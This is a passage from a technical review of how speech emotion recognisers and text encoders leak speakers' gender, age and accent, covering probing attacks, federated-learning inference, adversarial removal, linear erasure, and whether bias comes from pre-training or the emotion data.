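DeepMoji therefore revealed these attributes about as well as encoders designed to find them, although it was trained on far more data. Elazar and Goldberg were not surprised, since people in different groups use some emojis differently. However, a computer had inferred the "race" labels from the location and wording of tweets, and the two categories were African-American English and Standard American English, so the probe was detecting dialect at least as much as race. Annotators had judged gender from users' names and photographs, and worked out age from birth dates or degree dates.

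### How the attacker and the test data change the result

Alsenani, Guha and Vinciarelli (2023), in *Privacy Risks in Speech Emotion Recognition*, varied the attacker and kept the emotion recogniser the same. They trained VGG16, a network designed for images, on pictures of the sound spectrum from IEMOCAP. It chose among four emotions with 63% accuracy. The attacker intercepted the output of an early layer and tried to determine the speaker's gender. The table gives the accuracy of attackers trained only to detect gender. Random guessing scored 0.49.

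| Attacker's network | Trained on IEMOCAP | Trained on RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, the same as the recogniser | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| VGG19, a close relative | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | not tested | 0.52 |

These figures all describe the same recogniser, so the low ones cannot mean that it contained little information about gender. Alsenani and colleagues appear to have trained each attacker on speech and then fed it the intercepted layer. If so, an attacker whose design differed from the recogniser's received input in a format it had not been trained on, and the table partly measures how compatible the two networks are. Someone who could run the encoder could avoid this problem by training a probe directly on its output, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost did.

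Training the attacker to recognise emotion as well made little difference, and the best accuracy was 0.95 either way. Accuracy varied more with the emotion in the clip. The VGG16 attacker trained on RAVDESS identified gender correctly for 88% of sad clips and 87% of neutral ones, but only 66% of angry ones, perhaps because anger raises a man's pitch towards the range in which many women normally speak. Leakage also tended to fall in deeper layers, so a device that runs more of the network before sending anything to a server would leak less.

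The choice of test data caused a similar dispute about text. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, reran part of the 2018 study. The team trained probes to recover gender and age from an encoder that predicts whether a tweet mentions another user. On held-out authors from the original collection, the probes were 56.8% accurate for gender and 67.9% for age. On two other sets of tweets, and on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts, accuracy was between 50.3% and 51.6%.

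Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned accidental features of one sample, which would not bias the encoder's decisions elsewhere. That is a good reason to test every probe on a new sample. But they did not retest race, where the signal was strongest, or DeepMoji, so their work does not overturn all the original results. A new sample is also not proven safe when an existing probe fails on it, because an attacker with labelled texts from the new source could train another probe and might find different clues.

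### Age, accent and identity

Most attacks on emotion models have targeted gender. For other attributes, some of the most detailed evidence comes from models with a different purpose.

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested how accurately gender, age and accent can be predicted from speaker embeddings, which are representations designed to tell one voice from another. It used self-reported attributes from 11,209 contributors to Common Voice, a public speech collection. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted features, predicted gender with 90% accuracy. A nonlinear probe, which can also use combinations of features, reached 91%. The linear and nonlinear probes reached 38% and 45% for three age bands, and 26% and 30% for accent.

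Olijslager and colleagues therefore rank gender as easiest to predict and accent as hardest, whereas the earlier work they review put age last. Their figures don't clearly establish whether age or accent is harder. Random guessing would be 33% accurate for three age bands and 20% for five accents, so the nonlinear probe was about ten points above chance for each. The groups also differed greatly in size. Since 80% of the speakers were men, always answering "man" would be about 80% accurate, and the 90% for gender is only about ten points better. Unweighted average recall would have avoided this problem.

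Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, examined four general audio encoders used to detect sounds such as alarms and coughs. One of them, YAMNet, has also been used as an encoder for emotion recognition. Given one two-second clip from each of five people, a probe identified the speaker of new clips with a balanced accuracy (the same measure as UAR) of 0.43 for YAMNet and up to 0.72 for CLAP, where chance is 0.20. Gender recall ranged from 0.73 to 1.00. However, the test used only 100 clips, and the same five people could appear in the probe's training and test data. A probe could therefore get gender right by recognizing the three men and two women individually, so the results do not show how well it would identify the gender of a new speaker.

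### Attributes revealed during training

Federated learning lets a company train a model without collecting anyone's recordings. The server sends the current model to people's devices, each device trains it on local recordings, and only the changes to the model's parameters go back. The server averages these changes, updates the model, and repeats the process.

The updates can still reveal a speaker's gender. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) used emotion recognisers and three collections of acted speech to simulate an attacker who could see one device's updates but not its recordings. The attacker trained imitation models on two of the collections, recorded the updates that men's and women's clips produced, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. This classifier then identified the gender of users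 in the third collection in 70% to 97% of attempts, depending on the collection, the audio features and how devices shared their updates.

Most of the information came from the network's first layer. When each device sent its raw gradients (the directions in which its data would move the parameters), the first layer alone gave an accuracy of 73% to 97%, compared with 55% to 65% for the last layer. The algebra of a neural network suggests why. The first layer computes z = Wx + b from the audio features x, and the gradients of the loss L are

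∂L/∂W = δxᵀ and ∂L/∂b = δ, where δ = ∂L/∂z

Each row of the first gradient is therefore a multiple of the audio features, and the second gradient gives the multiplier. For a batch of clips, the first gradient is a sum of these products, which blurs the features but doesn't hide what the clips have in common, such as the speaker's gender.

The attacks succeeded most often on the collections with 10 and 12 speakers, whose recordings the researchers divided among many simulated devices. On CREMA-D, with 91 speakers, the attacks succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that CREMA-D's greater variety of speakers made the attacks harder.

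They also tried differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to the updates. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one sample, the noise must keep the probability of any result from one within a fixed factor of its probability from the other:

Pr(M(D)) ≤ e^ε Pr(M(D′)) + δ

In this formula, M is the noisy procedure and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 10 or below, the attack failed, but emotion recognition became much worse. At ε = 1,000, the recogniser lost only 1% to 2% on two collections and 4% to 5% on CREMA-D, and an attacker with a single update did much worse than before. An attacker who collected several updates could infer gender again. This is understandable, since a guarantee with a factor of e^1000 offers practically no protection, and combining many noisy updates averages out the noise.

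Feng and colleagues tested only gender. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025), Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues tested more attributes, but on models that transcribe speech rather than recognise emotion. Each device adjusted a model using one recording. The attacker reduced each block of the model's parameters to its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, then chose the group whose average statistics were closest. Across three models, accuracy was 94% to 100% for age, 80% to 100% for native or non-native accent, and only 46% to 64% for gender.

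Al-Ali and colleagues think an unfamiliar voice makes a model change more, and in a more distinctive way. To test this, they first trained one model on 137 clips in ten accents. The attack had previously identified each accent with at least 90% accuracy, but afterwards its accuracy was 20% or lower for all ten. The attack still worked on other accents, such as Polish and Japanese. The models' earlier training data already included plenty of men and women, which would explain the low figures for gender.

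The explanation fits accent better than age, because the age test compared two ordinary adult groups, aged 18 to 24 and 35 to 44. It also included only 70 speakers, all men. It is too early to conclude that updates from emotion recognisers reveal age better than gender. Feng and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and gave the attacker complete gradients, whereas Al-Ali and colleagues adjusted large existing models and gave the attacker a summary of the result. Any of these differences could have changed which attribute was easiest to find.

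### Adversarial removal

The usual way to hide an attribute is to train the encoder against a probe. A gender classifier, called the adversary, learns to predict gender from the representation while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. If θ stands for the encoder's parameters, and L_emo and L_gen for the losses of the emotion classifier and the adversary, the encoder should minimise

L_emo − λL_gen

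The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary makes mistakes, and λ sets the size of the reward. With a step size of η, each training step changes the encoder as follows:

θ ← θ − η(∂L_emo/∂θ − λ ∂L_gen/∂θ)

The adversary, however, has to reduce L_gen, so the two parts of the network need the same gradient with opposite signs. A gradient reversal layer between them solves this. On the forward pass it hands the representation h to the adversary unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. By the chain rule, the encoder then receives

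(∂L_gen/∂h) × (−λ) × (∂h/∂θ) = −λ ∂L_gen/∂θ

The adversary is on the other side of the layer and receives its own gradient with the normal sign, so the whole network can train in one pass.

Jaiswal and Mower Provost retrained their networks with such an adversary and kept only the versions in which the adversary's UAR on held-out data was at chance. They then trained a new attacker on the finished representations. The table gives UAR for the activation models before and after adversarial training. Chance is 0.5 for gender and 0.33 for emotion.

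| Input and collection | Attacker predicts gender | Model predicts activation |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, MSP-Improv | 0.65 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Audio, MSP-Podcast | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Audio, IEMOCAP | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| Audio, MuSE | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Text, IEMOCAP | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.56 |
| Text, MuSE | 0.62 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.58 |
| Both, IEMOCAP | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
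| Both, MuSE | 0.69 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.65 |

For the IEMOCAP audio model, this raises the privacy metric from 0.30 to 0.43. The new attacker still beats chance in every row, even though the adversary used in training could not.

Training the models to hide gender did little harm to emotion recognition, and the text models even improved. Jaiswal and Mower Provost think these models had been relying on false associations between gender and emotion. On MSP-Improv, however, the audio model's UAR for activation fell by 0.01 for men and 0.05 for women, widening the gap between them from 0.03 to 0.07. The other collections showed no such pattern.

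A larger λ did not reliably hide more information. For the MuSE audio model, the privacy metric was 0.39 at λ = 0.5, 0.45 at 0.75 and 0.41 at 1. Using separate adversaries for sound and text, instead of one for the combined representation, improved the metric by 0.01 or 0.02. But it also made membership identification easier in all four cases, which Jaiswal and Mower Provost do not discuss. For activation on IEMOCAP, for example, membership identification rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

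Elazar and Goldberg had already found the same failure in text. Their adversaries finished at about 50% accuracy, but new attackers with the same design did better on the same data. The table shows the attackers' accuracy on balanced data.

| Encoder's task | Attribute | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
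| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race and sentiment rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and groups of adversaries each helped in some cases, but none removed all the leakage. Using five adversaries together reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task, and with λ = 5 the sentiment model never did better than chance. Barrett and colleagues' doubts about gender and age also apply to these results, although their attackers still did slightly better than chance on held-out authors from the same collection.

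One weakness of gradient reversal is that it trains the encoder to increase the adversary's loss, which the encoder can do by causing wrong predictions as well as by hiding the attribute. An adversary with no information about gender assigns each of two genders a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the encoder can make it assign the correct gender a probability of only 0.1 every time, the loss rises to 2.30. But the representation then contains gender perfectly, and a new classifier could recover it by reversing the adversary's answers. The adversary keeps learning, so it won't make the same errors for long, but its failure at the end of training proves only that one classifier, in its current state, can't predict the attribute correctly.

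Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, try to avoid this in an emotion recogniser, though their target is the speaker's identity and not gender or age. Their system alternates between two steps. It first trains a classifier to identify the speaker, and then freezes that classifier while it trains the encoder. In the second step, the encoder's reward depends on the entropy of the classifier's answer:

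H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to speaker k. Entropy is highest when all speakers are equally likely, so the encoder scores lower when the classifier is confidently wrong than when it is uncertain. Choi and colleagues also use a much stronger classifier than most earlier work did, a network designed for recognising speakers, so that the encoder has to remove subtler clues.

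On new speakers from IEMOCAP, Choi and colleagues report an average recall of 60.6% for SISER, compared with 57.0% for the same system with gradient reversal and 56.5% for plain wav2vec 2.0. The gain may be smaller, because the paper gives SISER's average validation result across ten divisions of the data as 62.7%, but the ten results it lists average 59.6%, compared with 59.2% for plain wav2vec 2.0. These figures measure emotion recognition, and Choi and colleagues did not train a new attacker to measure how much speaker information remained.

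Removing all information about a speaker's identity would also remove information about gender, since identity determines gender, but removing only some of it may not. When Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained their audio models of activation against a speaker classifier, membership identification fell from 0.71–0.75 to 0.58–0.62, but an attacker could still predict gender with a UAR of 0.60–0.65. Adding a gender adversary reduced that to 0.54–0.57, with little further effect on emotion recognition.

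How much removing a speaker attribute harms a model depends on the model's main task. Olijslager and colleagues applied gradient reversal to speaker embeddings, which have to distinguish voices. As λ rose from 0.2 to 5, the probability that the model would score a matching pair of recordings above a non-matching pair fell from 0.83 to 0.62, where chance is 0.5. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell to 70% for gender but hardly changed for age and accent. Gender helps distinguish voices, so removing it harms a speaker embedding more than it harms most of the emotion models.

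### Linear erasure

*BLIND* (2022), which presents a way to reduce bias in text models without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical in its own trials. It describes later methods by Ravfogel and colleagues as a better way to address attribute leakage. One of these, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), edits representations after the model has been trained and doesn't use adversarial training. It trains a linear probe to predict gender, then removes from every representation the direction that the probe uses to separate men from women. It repeats this with new probes until a linear probe can do no better than chance.

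A later method, LEACE, reaches the same goal in a single step. For an attribute with two groups, let d be the difference between the groups' average representations, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Each representation h then becomes

h′ = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

After this change, the group averages differ by d − d = 0. The formula does not include the person's gender, so a system can apply it to new people whose gender it does not know.

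If two groups have the same average representation, no linear probe can predict the group with a lower average loss than a constant answer, under the log loss or any other loss that is convex in the probe's score. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this. A linear probe gives each representation h a score w·h + b. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Both groups have the same average score, so giving that score to everyone does at least as well as the probe.

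The guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to compute the averages. Suppose that after erasure one feature is −1 for half of the men, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every woman. Both groups average 0, but a nonlinear probe can tell them apart perfectly. Even a simple threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies half the men and all the women, for a UAR of 0.75. This does not contradict the guarantee, which concerns loss, not the share of correct answers.

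Erasure can also remove information about emotion. If the men in the data are angry more often than the women, the difference between the two averages partly reflects anger, so the formula removes some of that information too. Balancing gender within each emotion label before computing the averages reduces this damage. Linear erasure may also work better for some attributes than others. In Olijslager and colleagues' speaker embeddings, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by about one percentage point on gender and seven on age, so linear erasure would probably leave more information about age than about gender.

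## Whether bias comes from the pre-trained model or the emotion data

Most speech emotion recognisers use an encoder that someone else trained on general speech, and are then trained on a much smaller set of emotion-labelled recordings. If a recogniser treats two groups differently, the cause could be either the encoder or the emotion data. The remedy depends on which, since many developers can correct an emotion dataset but few can afford to train a new encoder. For gender, the evidence suggests that the bias comes mainly from the emotion data. Encoders associate some groups' voices with pleasant speech, but it is much less clear that these associations carry over to recognisers.

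### Measuring associations in an encoder

Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*. It measures whether an encoder represents one group's voices as more similar to pleasant-sounding speech than another group's voices. It is modeled on the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people link, say, young and old faces with pleasant and unpleasant things.

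The test needs four sets of clips, for example women (X), men (Y), pleasant speech (A) and unpleasant speech (B). For each clip, the researcher averages the encoder's output over time within each layer and adds the layers together. The similarity of two of the resulting representations is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each clip w from X or Y then gets an association score:

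s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over B)

The effect size compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of s over all the clips in X and Y together. A small invented example shows the calculation.

| Clip | Mean cosine with pleasant clips | Mean cosine with unpleasant clips | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
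| Woman 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Man 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −0.02 |

The women's average is 0.04, the men's is 0, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0283, so d = 0.04/0.0283 = 1.41. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2.

The value of d can be large even when the difference in similarity is small. If every s in the table were a tenth as big, d would still be 1.41, though a difference that small might have no practical effect on a recogniser.

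Slaughter and colleagues tested 16 encoders from the widely used wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families. Their pleasant and unpleasant clips came from the Morgan Emotional Speech Set, in which six white actors aged 19 to 21 read neutral sentences in happy, sad, angry or calm voices. Ten listeners had rated the recordings for valence. The researchers used each actor's ten highest-rated clips as the pleasant set and ten lowest-rated clips as the unpleasant set, 60 of each. They compared six pairs of groups, with 57 to 60 clips per group, and matched the groups on gender, age and wording where they could.

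| First group | Second group | Encoders favouring the first |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–19 | Aged 57–93 | 15 of 16 |
| US accent | Korean accent | 15 of 16 |
| Women | Men | 14 of 16 |
| European-American | African-American | 14 of 16 |
| Without dysarthria (a speech condition caused by muscle weakness) | With dysarthria | 14 of 16 |
| Human voice | Synthetic voice | 6 of 16 |

In implicit association tests, people favour the first group in all six comparisons. Slaughter and colleagues report that 79 of the 96 results go in the same direction, but the figures in the table add up to 78.

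Some of these results depend on the choice of recordings. With British speakers, only 2 of the 16 encoders favoured younger voices, although that test had 12 clips per group and counted people as old from the age of 38. The average result for US and Korean accents reversed with clips from an earlier psychology experiment, which had one speaker per accent. In the comparison by race, the European-American and African-American clips came from two separate collections of interviews, so a difference in recording conditions could look like an association with race.

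### What the score picks up

Slaughter and colleagues suggest that encoders may learn these associations from their training data, for example if people with one style of speech express pleasant emotions more often in that data. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines other possible influences, using encoders of different designs that all learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks. The table compares pairs of encoders with nearly the same number of parameters, along with two kinds of acoustic features computed by a fixed formula.

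| Encoder or features | d for age | d for accent | d for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, 3 wide layers | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 12 narrow layers | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| HuBERT, 3 wide layers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| HuBERT, 12 narrow layers | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| MFCCs (a compact summary of the sound spectrum) | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Spectrogram | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.17 |

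The gender score for wav2vec 2.0 can be 0.07 or 0.85 on identical data, depending on the shape of the network. Scores also tended to rise as pre-training went on.

Lin and colleagues conclude that encoders amplify social bias compared with classic acoustic features, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this conclusion. It holds for most of the encoders Lin's team tested. However, MFCCs, which are computed by a fixed formula rather than learned from data, still have a gender score of 0.50. The women's voices must have been acoustically more similar to the clips that listeners found pleasant. Some of an encoder's score probably has the same origin, so it would be wrong to attribute all of d to learned stereotypes.

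The same study also shrank the encoders. Removing rows from some of their internal layers generally lowered the gender score, while training a smaller network to imitate the original raised it. The researchers checked that the smaller encoders could still recognise speech sounds but did not build emotion recognisers on them.

### Whether recognisers inherit the associations

Slaughter and colleagues trained small emotion recognisers on top of each of the 16 encoders to predict valence, using all 1,800 clips in the Morgan set, and then ran them on the clips from the six comparisons. In 66 of 96 tests (69%), the recognisers predicted higher valence for the group that the encoder associated with pleasant speech.

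If each test were a fair coin toss, 66 or more matches would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. But the 96 tests are not independent, because each comparison used the same clips for all 16 encoders, and many of the encoders were trained on the same audiobooks. If the matches within a comparison have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + 15ρ, and a ρ of just 0.17 would make the result statistically insignificant at the 5% level. It is more cautious to count the six comparisons instead of the 96 tests. The average directions agreed in five of the six, and five or more agreements would occur by chance 11% of the time.

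A coin toss is also the wrong baseline. Suppose that the encoders favour the group people favour in a share p of the tests, and the recognisers do so in a share q. If the two are unrelated, they will still agree in this share of tests:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The researchers' count gives a p of 0.82. If q were 0.80, the expected agreement would be 69%, the same as they observed. The published totals are compatible with any q between 0.51 and 0.86. A high q would not rule out inheritance, because the encoders could all share a bias and pass it on. But an encoder's own score would then do little to predict how its recogniser behaves.

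The two measurements also have a built-in tendency to agree, because both base "pleasant" on recordings of the same six young actors. The association score is itself a rough valence predictor, since it rates a clip by its resemblance to 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant recordings. The recognisers' training data included the same 120 recordings.

Finally, Slaughter and colleagues treat any difference in predicted valence as bias because they had matched the clips. That is a strong assumption, since one person can sound more cheerful than another when reading the same paragraph. Ratings of these clips by a varied group of listeners would have helped separate bias from real differences in how the speakers sound.

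### Emo-bias and the case for the emotion data

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Emo-bias*, which covers only gender. They trained 96 recognisers, 16 on each of six emotion collections (two in Mandarin and four in English). For each collection, 15 recognisers used different pre-trained encoders and one used filterbank features, which record the energy in each frequency band and involve no pre-training.

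Most of the recognisers had slightly higher overall F1 scores for women, but the gaps for some individual emotions were much larger. On BIIC-Podcast, a Mandarin collection, F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men, and F1 for happy speech was about 29 points higher for women. With the encoder XLS-R, for example, these gaps were 24.1 and 28.0 points, while the average over all emotions differed by only 2.9 points.

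These patterns varied much more between collections than between encoders. The gap for neutral speech on BIIC-Podcast was 24 to 28 points for all nine encoders that the paper lists. Even the recogniser without a pre-trained encoder had an average gap per emotion of 7.6 points on this collection, compared with 8.4 to 11.3 for those with one. Its gaps were very small on several other collections, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its poor accuracy.

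They then asked whether the gaps followed the label frequencies. For each recogniser, they calculated how much more common each emotion was among women's clips than among men's, and correlated this with the F1 gap for that emotion. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 on the four acted collections and from 0.22 to 0.62 on the two podcast collections.

Each correlation covers only four to eleven emotions. With four, it must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. With eight, as in each podcast collection, it must exceed 0.71, and none of the 32 podcast correlations does. However, the correlations were positive on all six collections, which supports the finding. If positive and negative were equally likely, this would happen by chance only once in 64 times.

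The choice of F1 is a more serious problem, because F1 depends on how common an emotion is in the test data. In the earlier example, the recogniser had the same error rates in groups A and B, but its F1 for anger would be 79% in group A, where 40% of the recordings were angry, and 70% in group B, where 20% were. For the collections tested by cross-validation, Lin and colleagues measured the imbalance on the whole collection, including the test clips. Some of the correlation could therefore appear even if the recognisers had learned nothing from the imbalance.

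To test the encoders, they computed the gender version of the SpEAT score for each one and correlated it with the recognisers' gender gap on pleasant minus unpleasant emotions. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56. The encoder Modified CPC had one of the lowest SpEAT scores (0.53) but the largest average F1 gap (6.3 points), while VQ-APC had the highest score (1.77) and an ordinary gap (5.2 points).

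The sign of the correlation depended partly on which clips defined "pleasant" and "unpleasant". It was positive for five of the six collections with the Morgan clips, but negative for five of the six with clips from a Mandarin collection. A measure that changes direction with its reference clips is a poor basis for choosing an encoder or for concluding that encoders do not matter.

### How both results can hold

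Slaughter and colleagues measured which group a recogniser rates as more pleasant, while Lin and colleagues measured which group's emotions it recognises more accurately. Suppose a recogniser tends to label women's speech as happy and men's as angry, and that half of each group's clips are happy and half are angry.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Happy clips labelled happy | 90% | 70% |
| Angry clips labelled angry | 70% | 90% |
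| All clips labelled happy | 60% | 40% |
| F1 for happiness | 82% | 78% |
| F1 for anger | 78% | 82% |

The recogniser labels women happy 20 percentage points more often than men, but F1 differs by only four points for each emotion because the extra correct answers come with extra wrong ones. A difference in label frequency can produce a nine-point F1 gap even when the recogniser does not favour a label for either gender. An encoder could therefore bias a recogniser's predictions considerably even if label frequencies explained most of the variation in F1.

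Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. Slaughter and colleagues trained their recognisers on only 1,800 clips, compared with at least 4,000 in *Emo-bias*, and more emotion data may reduce the encoder's influence. Slaughter and colleagues also checked only whether the directions matched, not whether stronger associations went with larger gaps.

All 15 encoders in *Emo-bias* associated women with pleasant speech, with scores from 0.29 to 1.77. A correlation across these encoders can therefore show whether bias in emotion recognition varies with the strength of that association, but not how much bias there would be without it.

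### Changing one source at a time

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by varying the emotion data while keeping the encoder and test clips the same. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) did this by increasing each emotion's existing gender imbalance in the training data. At a ratio of 1:20, for example, the MSP-Podcast training set had 3,357 angry clips from men and 167 from women, but 102 sad clips from men and 2,051 from women. The table gives the root mean square, across all emotions, of the gap in true positive rate between men and women. The encoder was a frozen WavLM.

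| Ratio in the training data | MSP-Podcast | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1:5 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1:10 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 1:20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 1:40 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The true positive rate does not depend on how common an emotion is in the test data, so it avoids the problem with F1. Replacing WavLM with another encoder, XLSR, made little difference. At a ratio of 1:20, the gap went from 0.19 to 0.18 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.28 to 0.25 on CREMA-D. These results are the best evidence that label imbalance causes unequal errors, through the mechanism in the earlier raised-voice example. However, the higher ratios are far more extreme than those in most real collections, and two encoders are a small sample.

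A gap remains even at 1:1. Some of it is noise, because a root mean square cannot be negative, so chance differences don't average out to zero. In one of the CREMA-D test sets, only seven of the sad clips are from men, so chance may explain much of the 0.10 gap. MSP-Podcast has a far larger test set, where chance would produce a gap of only about 0.04. The rest could come from the encoder, the raters or differences in how men and women express emotion.

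Ogunnubi and colleagues found similar stability when they fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D. They trained a second model to predict each recogniser's error from the speaker's attributes and some of the speech features. For each of the six emotions, sex affected the error in the same direction with both encoders. Error was higher for men on happy and fearful clips, and for women on angry, disgusted, neutral and sad clips. The actors in CREMA-D performed every emotion, so unequal label frequencies are an unlikely cause. However, WavLM is based on HuBERT, so the two might share a bias. The researchers also split the clips at random, so the same actors could appear in both the training and test data.

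In at least one case, changing the encoder reversed the gap between women and men. *Learning More with Less* (2025) adapted an encoder to new languages with unlabelled speech before training it on emotion. Without this step, the recogniser was correct for 74% of women and 54% of men in an Urdu emotion collection. With a version of the step that compared clips from the same speaker with clips from others, the figures were 41% and 73%. A version without this comparison gave 55% and 66%. The researchers suspect that the unlabelled Urdu speech, most of which came from men, caused the reversal. The emotion collection was also 86% male, so the women's figures may rest on few clips. The other collections showed no such reversal.

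Fairness on one emotion collection may also not carry over to another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) study recognisers trained on one collection and used on another, and stress that accuracy and gender fairness in the new setting are separate matters.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns gender, and the encoder may matter more for accent and age. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) studied this for transcription in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* by attaching a very simple decoder to each layer of several encoders and comparing error rates between groups. Non-native speakers and children had the largest disadvantages, which began in the first layers. Fine-tuning the encoders on transcription reduced errors overall but left the gaps about as large, even with adversarial training.

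Herron and colleagues conclude that the gaps arise during pre-training. Yet an encoder trained only on French showed the same pattern for English speakers, which suggests that the mix of speakers in the pre-training data is not the only cause. Some voices may be harder for any encoder of this kind to represent. It is unclear whether such gaps also affect emotion labels, because transcription depends on fine phonetic detail that an emotion recogniser may not need.

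### The same dispute about text

Researchers have debated this question for longer in text models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", their term for the idea that a fine-tuned model inherits social bias from pre-training. They used RoBERTa, a text encoder, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia.

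Changing the encoder had little effect on the gender gaps in a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. With random weights in place of the pre-trained ones, the gaps across occupations after fine-tuning correlated at 0.93 with the original gaps. A method for removing gender bias from the encoder reduced its gender associations, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she". In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while a large change in the encoder's own bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

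Correcting the fine-tuning data was not enough either. After Steed and colleagues balanced "he" and "she" within each occupation, the pattern of gaps still correlated at 0.94 with the original. Balancing the counts does not change how the biographies describe men and women. In the toxicity task, deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term reduced the bias against that term only when the encoder had no pre-training. The pre-trained version labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and the researchers think it could do so even if the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data. So even if the emotion data are the main source of a gap, the encoder could limit how much rebalancing them helps.

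Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) challenge the view that pre-training matters little. In *Bias after Prompting*, they argue that earlier studies measured bias differently before and after adaptation, so a weak correlation was to be expected. They used the same measure before and after prompting on four large language models. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and they measured how much more often a model linked an occupation to "he" than to "she". Across 40 occupations, the bias before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94.

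Their point about mismatched measures applies equally to the dispute over speech, where one side compares directions and the other compares F1 scores. The high correlation is less surprising, because prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds little or no data that could override what it learned earlier. The size of the bias can still change when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a prompt that gave no examples, although its pattern across occupations persisted. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. But if a developer builds an emotion recogniser only by prompting a general model, there is no emotion training set to rebalance, so any remedy has to start with the model or the prompt.

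## Whether more leakage means more unequal results

Leakage makes unequal errors possible, but the amount of leakage is a poor predictor of how unequal they will be. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the two are closely linked in speech encoders, while experiments on text models have often found a weak link or none. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A recogniser's errors depend on whether its final layers use group information and whether recordings with the same emotion label still reveal the group, but an ordinary probe measures neither.

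### How overlap can force a gap

Imagine each recording as a point on a flat sheet, and a simple classifier that scores anger by how far to the right the point lies. Women's recordings are, on average, a distance δ from men's, in a direction at an angle θ to the one the classifier reads. The average scores of the two groups then differ by

D = δ cos θ

At a right angle the difference is zero, even if a probe could separate the groups perfectly. At 60° the difference is half of δ.

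A difference in average scores usually makes error rates unequal. Suppose men's recordings without anger have an average score of 0. If δ is 1 and θ is 60°, women's recordings without anger average 0.5. If both groups' scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, and the recogniser reports anger above a score of 1, its false positive rate is 16% for men and 31% for women.

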